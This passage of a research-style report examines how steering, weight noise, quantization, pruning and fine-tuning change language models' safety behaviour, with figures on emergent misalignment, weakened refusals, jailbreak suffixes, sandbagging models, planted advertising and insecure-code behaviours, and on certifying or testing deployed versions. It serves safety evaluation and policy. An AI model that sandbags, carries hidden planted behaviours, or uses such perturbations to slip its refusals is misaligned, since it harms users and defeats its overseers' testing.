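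They also proved that steering in either direction damages the simplified model's predictions. Near zero, the damage grows with α², while the change in a token's probability is roughly proportional to α. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to a quarter but the change in probability only to about half, so weak steering can have the intended effect with relatively little damage. In the real models, too, prediction error was lowest without steering.

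Real transformers rescale their activations, which the simplified model leaves out. At very large strengths, where αv is much larger than everything else, the output therefore depends only on v, and the same few tokens become the most likely whatever the user asked. This is a reason to expect gibberish at large enough strengths, as in the invented example.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report the closest measured counterpart to that example in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, recorded how its activations changed, and added that change to the original model as a steering vector. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests and counted the answers that were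 both harmful and coherent.

The share of answers that were both coherent and harmful rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. Coherence also fell. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at 3 and four at 5. Most of the coherent answers at a strength of 3 were still harmful (40 of 63). Cao and colleagues conclude that the fall in harmful answers above 2.5 should not be read as a recovery of safety.

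The exact heights of the points are less certain, because in other experiments the paper reports both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appear to be the same model, strength, layers and prompts. However, a difference of that size could not explain the whole curve.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same pattern for personality traits. Expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate steering strengths and then declined, while coherence fell steadily. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly saw concepts level off instead of declining. This may be because their judges accepted any word related to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense.

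The outcome that steering favours most should not reverse. This fits *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where refusals rose with steering strength until they levelled off. They levelled off at lower strengths for directions related to safety than for directions related to what the model was unable to do.

The direction of the vector matters as well as its size. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), random vectors of various strengths produced misaligned answers only 0.16% of the time, although just 59% of the answers were coherent. Cao and colleagues also built a vector from secure code. At a strength of 3, it caused no harmful answers and left all but one of 613 answers coherent. However, they cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened refusals.

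### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers can weaken refusals by steering a model for something unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models to be more compliant with ordinary requests or to write their answers in JSON, a standard data format. Both kinds of steering had the intended effect. In Llama 2 7B, steering for JSON raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. In Llama 3 8B, steering for compliance raised that rate from 2% to 38.5%.

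Steering changed the models' probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, which is also where harmless fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals. This connects the theorem, which is about single tokens, to the behaviour of whole answers.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested steering towards nine traits on six models. In an extreme case, steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised attack success from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering changed this model's attack success by only 3.3 percentage points on plain requests, but by 20.6 points when the prompt also told the model to begin its answer with a compliant sentence.

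Some traits made models safer. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems generally lowered attack success, for instance, so the meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Its overlap with the refusal direction was a better one. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then steering changes the model's activity along it from r · h to

r · (h + αv) = r · h + α‖v‖ cos θ

where h is the original activity and θ the angle between v and r. A vector that points partly against r should therefore reduce refusals, and one that points partly along it should increase them. With the compliant opening sentence, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models. It accounted for only 2% in Qwen 3B, although it did predict the effects in that model with other prompts.

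Overlap explains why some vectors help and others harm, but the formula does not predict a reversal, because doubling α doubles the push. The statistical test could not have found a reversal either, because Li and colleagues summarised each trait by the difference in attack success between strengths of −1.5 and +1.5, the two ends of the range. A curve that rose and then fell back to its starting level between them would have looked like no effect.

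Overlap with a single direction also explains only part of the harm. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on safety shrank by only 11% to 25%. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for a better direction to remove. They trained it to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting refusals of harmless ones and keeping the steering's intended effect.

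| Average attack success | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 13% to 45% of the increase. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, probably because the training also rewarded extra refusals of harmful requests. The harmful part of a steering vector therefore seems separable from the useful part, but it is not the standard refusal direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason. In Qwen 2.5 3B, several distinct directions could control refusal about equally well, so a vector could avoid one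 and still affect the others.

### One mechanism fails before another

A reversal can also come from two mechanisms that both weaken steadily. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only if it is still able to write one and nothing blocks it. Let A(s) be the share of cases in which the ability survives a perturbation of strength s, and B(s) the share in which the block survives. If the two are independent,

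harmful answers = A(s) × (1 − B(s))

Both A and B fall as s grows, but their combination can rise first. If ability drops from 100% to 95% while the block drops from 95% to 80%, harmful answers increase from 5% to 19%. If ability then collapses to 30% and the block disappears, harmful answers peak in between and end at 30%. Harm rises as long as the unblocked share grows proportionally faster than ability shrinks. If ability collapses first, there may be no peak.

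This resembles the example with three outcomes, but it doesn't require steering or any particular formula for the two curves. There could also be more than one peak, since A and B could each fall in several steps.

The best evidence for different tolerances comes from Egashira and colleagues' compromised coding model. Moderate weight noise stopped the model from writing insecure code, and only stronger noise destroyed its coding ability. Similarly, rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits can undo the unlearning and leave the knowledge intact.

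The same explanation fits the rise in sandbagging models' scores under noise, but the evidence is less direct because a test score depends on both a model's ability and its underperformance. Stochastic resonance has a related cause, though the watermark studies have not shown it.

Under weight noise, Mistral's refusals failed well before its general knowledge, while Llama and Qwen lost both together. If responses reverse because refusals and general knowledge tolerate different amounts of noise, Mistral should show a higher and wider peak in coherent harmful answers than the other two models. Counting those answers at each noise level would test this.

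### Defences fitted to one strength

A defence may work only against perturbations like those it was trained on. The main example is the Zephyr model that was adversarially trained on suffixes of only one length. It resisted long suffixes better than short ones.

However, the protection did not weaken again when suffixes became longer than those in training. The model apparently learned a minimum length instead of an exact one. This explains why attack success fell as suffixes grew, but not why attacks with very short suffixes seemed to succeed more often than attacks with none. That initial rise could come from the extra chances an attacker gets by trying 25 different suffixes, or partly from judging errors.

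Retraining the model on several suffix lengths would test whether the training length is the cause. If it is, protection should begin at shorter suffixes than before. If protection still begins at the same length, the cause is more likely to be how the model processes suffixes in general.

It is also unclear whether Li and Kasneci's repair works at high steering strengths. They trained it at strengths of 0.5 or less because the model's response is roughly linear there, which makes the harmful part of the vector easier to isolate. A linear response doesn't reverse, so good results in that range are weak evidence about much stronger steering.

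An attack can also be fitted to one perturbation strength, which may be why the planted advertising phrase peaked at one learning rate. The researchers could test this by building the same attack around a different learning rate and checking whether the peak moves to that rate.

### Averages that reverse on their own

An average across models can reverse even if no single model does. Suppose light pruning raises attack success in one model from 10% to 30%, and heavy pruning leaves it at 30%. In another model, attack success stays at 40% under light pruning and falls to 10% under heavy pruning. Their average rises from 25% to 35%, then falls to 20%. Quality and safety moved together in some of Kadadekar's compressed models and diverged in others, which shows why such averages are risky.

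Responses can also reverse through Simpson's paradox, in which every group moves one way and the total moves the other because the mix of groups changes. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces the name to a 1972 paper by Blyth. In an invented example, a tester sends 100 direct requests and 100 jailbreak prompts at each noise level and leaves out any answer that makes no sense. Strong noise garbles 80 of the answers to jailbreak prompts, so only 20 of them are counted.

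| Noise | Harmful answers, direct requests | Harmful answers, jailbreak prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 100 (4%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |
| Moderate | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Strong | 12 of 100 (12%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 22 of 120 (18%) |

The harm rate keeps rising in both groups, but the overall rate rises and then falls because fewer of the readable answers come from the more dangerous group. Li and colleagues also leave out incomprehensible answers when they calculate attack success. This probably made little difference to their results, since such answers made up less than 5% of all answers in almost every test.

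*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training that targeted one kind of bias had side effects on other kinds. The combined data showed none, but when the researchers separated the contexts, they found significant harm in ambiguous ones, for example on questions about disability and physical appearance.

Averaging can also hide reversals. In the steering theorem, the position of a token's peak depends on the prompt. If harm peaks at a different strength for each request, the average over many requests will have a lower, broader peak than most of the individual curves, and a tester might miss it. Plotting each group of requests separately helps with both problems.

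### Matching causes to cases

The table gives the likeliest cause of the main reported reversals, together with the evidence for that cause.

| Reversal | Likeliest cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under steering | Gibberish replaces compliance | Good: Cao and colleagues scored harm and coherence separately |
| Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits | Rounding erases the correction before the knowledge | Good for the return; the expected fall at 2 bits is untested |
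| Sandbagging models' scores under noise | Underperformance is more fragile than ability | Indirect, from total scores |
| Zephyr's weakness to short suffixes | The defence responds to long strings | Indirect: the model also refused harmless requests with long suffixes |
| Probe errors that peak after 25 training steps | Later training undoes part of an early shift | Partial: activations moved back, but in single runs |
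| Planted phrase that peaks at one learning rate | Unclear | A phrase count can't separate overwriting from damaged writing |
| Attack success that dips after training on a model's own answers | Unclear, possibly chance | Single runs or differences close to normal variation |
| Llama 2's refusals, highest at 20% pruning | Unclear | A matching peak in attention to the harmful words |

The rise in refusals under pruning is the hardest case to explain. Gibberish can't account for it, and neither can a changing mix of prompts, since every version of the model received the same ones. The steering theorem doesn't apply directly, because pruning deletes weights instead of pushing activations further along one direction.

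The reversal may come from two mechanisms that tolerate different amounts of pruning. Light pruning might weaken the model's response to jailbreak templates, while heavier pruning also weakens refusal itself. The peak in attention is consistent with this. A more direct test would impose the 20% pruned model's attention pattern on the unpruned model and check whether it refuses more often. A second test would impose the same pattern on the 30% pruned model and run the same templates. If refusals stayed low, something other than the change in attention would have to explain the decline at heavier pruning.

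## When can safety be inferred for untested conditions?

A tester can infer safety under an untested condition only by assuming some link between that condition and the tested ones. The usual assumptions are easy to use but hard to justify for real models. One method replaces the assumption with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only changes far smaller than those made by ordinary fine-tuning. A short test of the exact version people will use is therefore usually better evidence than an inference from another version.

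| Assumption | What the tester runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm never falls as strength rises | One test at the greatest strength | Reversals break it |
| Harm changes by at most L per unit of strength | Tests at regular intervals | Nobody knows L for a real model |
| The weights move only a short distance, and users get noisy copies | An estimate of the noisy copies' average score | The distance is tiny |
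| Future conditions resemble a random sample | Tests of that sample | Attackers don't choose at random |
| A model that has passed its tests is at least as dangerous | A quick comparison with that model | The untested model may refuse less |

### Limiting the slope

The bracketing inference rests on the first assumption in the table. A tester can check that assumption only by testing the strengths in between, which is the work the inference is meant to save. The assumption holds automatically only when an attacker can choose any change up to a limit.

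A weaker assumption is that harm can't change too quickly. Let L be the most that harm can rise or fall per unit of strength, and suppose tests at two strengths a distance d apart give results f₁ and f₂. At a distance x beyond the first test, harm can be no higher than f₁ + Lx. It also has to get back to f₂ by the second test, so it can be no higher than f₂ + L(d − x). Averaging the two limits gives

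harm between the tests ≤ (f₁ + f₂ + Ld) / 2

In the invented model that moved from refusal to compliance to gibberish under steering, the slope of the compliance rate equals the compliance rate times the refusal rate minus the gibberish rate, so it can't exceed 1/4 per unit of steering strength. Tests at strengths of 0 and 8 find 5% and 14% compliance. The upper bound on compliance between those strengths is then (5% + 14% + 8 × 25%) / 2, or about 110%, which is useless because compliance can't exceed 100% anyway. The actual peak between the two tests is 72%.

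With tests 0.4 apart, Ld/2 is 5 percentage points, so a peak between two adjacent tests can be at most 5 points above the average of their results. Covering the range from 0 to 8 takes 21 tests. The results at 4.4 and 4.8 are 71.6% and 71.4%, so the bound between them is 76.5%. The true peak is 0.4 points above their average, so the bound is conservative, but it is now tight enough to be useful.

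The same formula gives the spacing a tester needs. To show that harm stays below a threshold T, the gap between neighbouring tests can be at most

d = (2T − f₁ − f₂) / L

With a threshold of 15% and L = 1/4, neighbouring tests that both give 5% can be up to 0.8 apart. If both give 14%, they can be only 0.08 apart, so checking a borderline model this way takes ten times as many tests as checking a very safe one. Sampling error narrows the allowed gap further. A result of 5% from 300 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, and using 8% for both neighbours reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.56.

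No formula gives L for a real model. Tests show only the average slope between two points, and the curve could be much steeper between them. In the weight-noise experiments of Chen and colleagues, the coding score of Qwen 2.5 7B never changed by more than 0.03 between neighbouring tests up to σ = 0.003. Between σ = 0.005 and σ = 0.0055, it fell from 0.45 to 0.11, a change more than eleven times as large. An estimate of L based on the earlier results would have been far too low.

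A limit L on how fast a safety measure can change is only useful if the distance between conditions can be measured. GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ files don't lie along one scale, so there is no distance between them to multiply by L. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour can also try to make it appear as abruptly as possible, so an L estimated from tested conditions may be too low.

### Using noise to obtain a known limit

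Randomized smoothing solves the problem of the unknown slope by changing what the tester measures. The tester adds Gaussian noise to the weights many times and takes the average score of the noisy copies. If the weights then move slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so the two averages can't differ much. This is true however jagged the underlying curve is. For a score between 0 and 1 and noise of size σ, the average can change by at most

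1 / (σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ

per unit of distance that the weights move.

Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers against small changes to a picture, and the defences that vote over altered copies of a prompt use a related idea. Chen and colleagues applied it to the weights of language models in order to limit how much safety fine-tuning can remove. They use a tighter version of the bound:

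average score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here p is the noisy copies' average score before fine-tuning, and D is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Their example is Qwen 2.5 7B with σ = 0.003 (an appendix gives 0.03 in one place, apparently a misprint). They estimated from repeated sampling that the model's noisy copies answer safely at least 90% of the time on AdvBench. The table applies the formula to several distances, including ones they measured for real fine-tuning.

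| Distance moved | Guaranteed safety score | What moves the weights this far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | No change |
| 0.001 | 83% | – |
| 0.003 | 61% | – |
| 0.01 | 2% | The edge of what Chen and colleagues call the guaranteed region |
| 0.071 | 0% | Training on harmful AdvBench examples |
| 0.25 | 0% | Training on Alpaca at a learning rate of 0.000003 |
| 3.14 | 0% | Training on Alpaca at a learning rate of 0.00001 |
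| 152 | 0% | Alibaba's own long-context version of the model |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the real changes falls within the guaranteed region. Even the smallest is seven times too large. A distance of 0.01 spread equally across all 7 billion weights would move each by about 0.00000012. Compression also falls far outside the region, because a rounding error of 0.001 in every weight moves the model a distance of about 84.

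The bound is this loose because it must hold in every direction, including the most damaging one. Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves the model by about 251, or 25,000 times the guaranteed distance, and usually does little harm. A larger σ would extend the guaranteed distance in proportion, provided the noisy copies still scored well. But ten times the noise would extend it to only 0.1, which is less than the mildest Alpaca training in the table moves the model.

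### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers the average score of noisy copies, but users normally run the model without noise. For the bound to apply, a developer would have to add new noise to the model for each request, changing billions of numbers every time. Using one noisy copy for everyone would be easier, and Chen and colleagues report that one copy usually scores about the same as the average. But their formula for how much a single copy's score can differ from the average depends on L, the unknown slope of the original, unsmoothed score.

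The guarantee also applies only to the requests and the judge behind the score. A 90% score on AdvBench implies nothing about jailbreak prompts.

Chen and colleagues also argue, less formally, that harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise of the same size, because it is meant to improve the model. If so, a developer could measure a model's tolerance to noise and treat the result as a rough upper limit on the damage from such fine-tuning. To test this, they trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights to tolerate noise and compared it with one trained normally. After both were fine-tuned on Alpaca, the prediction error on their original training text rose from 2.97 to 3.37 in the noise-tolerant model and from 2.94 to 3.49 in the normally trained one.

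That supports a link between tolerating noise and forgetting less, but only in a very small model and for text prediction rather than refusals. The experiments on harmless fine-tuning are better evidence about refusals, and in some of them a hundred ordinary examples removed most of a model's protection. The distances in the table also count against the argument, because a tester can't tell from how far the weights have moved whether safety has held. Training on harmful examples moved Qwen's weights by only 0.071, and Chen and colleagues found that safety collapses quickly in that direction. The long-context version's weights moved about 2,000 times as far, in a direction where safety held up as well as it does under random noise.

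### Combinations multiply the tests

A deployed model usually differs from the tested one in several ways at once. Suppose a developer offers five levels of precision, six temperatures, four system prompts, three fine-tuned versions and three server programs. These options give 1,080 combinations. Collecting about 2,000 answers for each, as in the study by Prasad and Pal, would require more than two million answers.

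Slope bounds require many tests even sooner. If one scale of strength needs 21 tests, a grid over two scales needs 441 and a grid over three needs 9,261.

The tester could instead change one setting at a time and assume that a combination of changes does no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This takes only 17 configurations, one baseline and 16 single changes. Prasad and Pal's results for quantization and temperature offer some support for the assumption, although some combinations were slightly worse than the sum. But Prasad and Pal studied only those two settings, and Vega and colleagues found three models in which deleting characters made random sampling more dangerous.

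A compromise is to test every pair of settings at least once. In this example that takes at least 30 configurations, because precision and temperature alone form 30 pairs. Testing pairs can catch two settings that are dangerous together but might miss a problem that arises only when three are combined.

It is also unclear which settings a tester could safely skip. Vega and colleagues ranked training-based defences as the strongest influence on safety in their results, followed by model size, quantization and random sampling. Prasad and Pal consider sampling a larger risk than quantization. The two rankings are compatible because Vega and colleagues looked at how often attacks succeeded, while Prasad and Pal were concerned with how often a model reverses its decision on the same request. A tester who doesn't vary temperature because it barely changes the average attack success rate would miss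 these reversals.

### Random, typical and hostile conditions

Random testing works well when the conditions are random. If a tester draws 300 sets of noise and the model passes with all of them, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than 1% of such draws (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). This requires no assumption about the shape of any curve.

The same calculation covers typical use only if the tester samples from what users do. Requests written by researchers may differ from real ones in wording and topic. The calculation is of little use against an attacker, because 300 random tests would probably miss a failure that occurs in 0.1% of conditions, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. For instance, Qwen's tolerance of random weight noise gave no protection against weight changes in the worst direction.

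Rare failures also matter without an attacker, because people send popular models billions of requests a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives a harmful answer when the same request is repeated, using 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, first with a single answer under greedy decoding and then with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

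| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer through error alone. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, because Olmo's figure is only 17.9%, but it might have made more mistakes with other models.

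Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They steer the model away from refusing, which makes harmful answers common, and then correct for the steering. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the steered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

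risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the steered one. Among 500 steered answers, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001 instead of 1, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's probability. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

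Steering too hard makes the estimate unstable, because the steered model gives answers that the original almost never would. The researchers therefore search for a moderate strength. They also mix in some of the original model's probabilities and can switch back to the original model after the first few words. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

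### Forecasting from a sample

The method also showed that the risk for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the risk for another. Grok 3, a model from xAI, reworded each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. A single greedy answer to the original question would almost certainly have been a refusal.

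Angell and colleagues then asked whether a sample of requests can predict the worst case among new ones. If F is the share of requests whose risk is below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is

1 − Fⁿ

If 0.1% of requests have a risk above 10%, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the predictions fitted the other 70% well.

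This was a fairly easy test, however. The paper describes a random split of the rewordings, so almost every original question would have had versions in both parts. The forecast has not been tested on new topics, and it assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample. The estimates also apply to one model at one temperature, so a compressed or fine-tuned version needs new ones. The method makes these repeat tests less work, but they are still necessary, and it requires access to the weights.

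### When do the rules require a new test?

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, describes following a voluntary code as an adequate way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the part on safety and security. Meta and Alibaba, whose Llama and Qwen models many people compress and fine-tune themselves, are not listed as signatories.

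The safety part of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, sets two levels of testing. Developers run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. The Code suggests defining these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access or what tools the model can use. Developers must also carry out a full risk assessment before release and whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that their earlier case for safety no longer holds.

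Under the Code, one ground for a new assessment is a material change in the model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it has the means to do, for example through further training, access to more tools or more computing power at run time. Other grounds include a new use of the model, a serious incident, and new evidence that the original tests don't reflect real conditions. If a developer's deliberate change to a model triggers a new assessment, the developer must finish it before releasing the changed version. The developer must also update its report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

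Compression is not among the examples. It would count if it materially changed the model's behavior, but a developer has to test the compressed version to find that out. The light evaluations could detect such a change if developers made each new compressed version a trigger point, which the Code allows but does not specifically require. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it creates no duty for someone who quantizes a downloaded model at home.

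OpenAI's safety rules have been changing quickly. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Part of the background was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's critical threshold for hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration. By November, the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing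 frontier AI risk*.

These reviews follow a model from training to release. They suit risks from increasing capability, since new abilities come mainly from training. A review tied to release doesn't by itself catch a later change, such as a switch to a cheaper 4-bit version of a model already in use.

### Relying on tests of a similar model

The Code also lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The assessed model, called the safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment. The developer must know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

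1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators or, in most cases, a public summary of its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

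*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it has less to prove about Sonnet.

The bracketing inference can also be applied to ability instead of strength. If risk never falls as ability rises, a safe result for the most capable model implies that less capable models are safe too. This assumption is quite reasonable for a risk like help with biological weapons, because a model that lacks the knowledge to make a weapon can't explain how to make one, even if it doesn't refuse.

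The inference is weaker when two models have nearly the same abilities but different safeguards, as a model and its compressed version may. The Code treats each version as a separate model for such comparisons. A compressed version will usually pass the second condition, because compression rarely improves test scores. In Kadadekar's results, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B had the same quality score as the original, but its refusal rate on harmful requests, measured by phrase-matching, was 21 percentage points lower. Some of that drop may come from the software, and the model is far too small for the Code to apply. A frontier model that changed in this way would keep its dangerous knowledge but lose some of its safeguards.

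The third condition should catch this, but it covers only known differences, and a developer who never counted the compressed version's refusals wouldn't know of any. Under the Code, developers should also leave a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error, but a short refusal test on both versions would be more direct.

### A short test of the exact version

Kadadekar concludes that, for the models, formats and safety outcomes he tested, good quality scores can't justify skipping a direct safety test. After checking refusals with both phrase-matching and a model judge, he rejected 14 of 45 compressed model versions for deployment. Nine of the 14 were AWQ or GPTQ files, and none was a GGUF file with more than five bits per weight. He still recommends reviewing those larger GGUF files instead of approving them automatically. His screen based on how refusals begin would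 let about half of the versions skip full safety testing.

The obvious objection to repeating every test for every version is that it would take too much time and computing power. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A developer that serves ten versions of a model and evaluates them one after another would need 200 business days, by which time it would probably have replaced the model. Safety work already competes for computing power, and OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20% overhead, according to Constantin. Most repeated tests would also find no change. Kadadekar accepted 31 of his 45 versions, and 4-bit storage left most of Prasad and Pal's models no easier to attack.

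Both arguments are sound, and they support different tests. The full evaluation measures what a model could do with expert users, and mild compression is unlikely to increase that. Checking whether the model still refuses is much quicker. Suppose the original gives 2 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, and the developer investigates any version that gives more than 5. An unchanged version would fail this test by chance about 1.5% of the time. A version whose true rate had risen to 22% would pass less than once in 100,000 tries, but one whose rate had only doubled to 4% would pass 79% of the time.

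A test of 100 requests is enough to find a collapse like the worst ones reported for compression and fine-tuning, but finding small declines and rare failures takes more requests or importance sampling. The test should use the temperature that customers will use and sample several answers per request. In Larsen's experiments, the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent results rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1.

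The short test has to use the actual model file and software. Fraser and colleagues found differences between identically trained models, so a matching training recipe is not enough. A company that fine-tunes a new copy every month can't rely on last month's result.

Testing a model on 100 harmful requests also won't reveal a planted behaviour unrelated to refusals, such as advertising. If the model comes from an untrusted source, the developer needs to compare ordinary answers before and after the change as well. Even then, a trigger that nobody tried could remain hidden.
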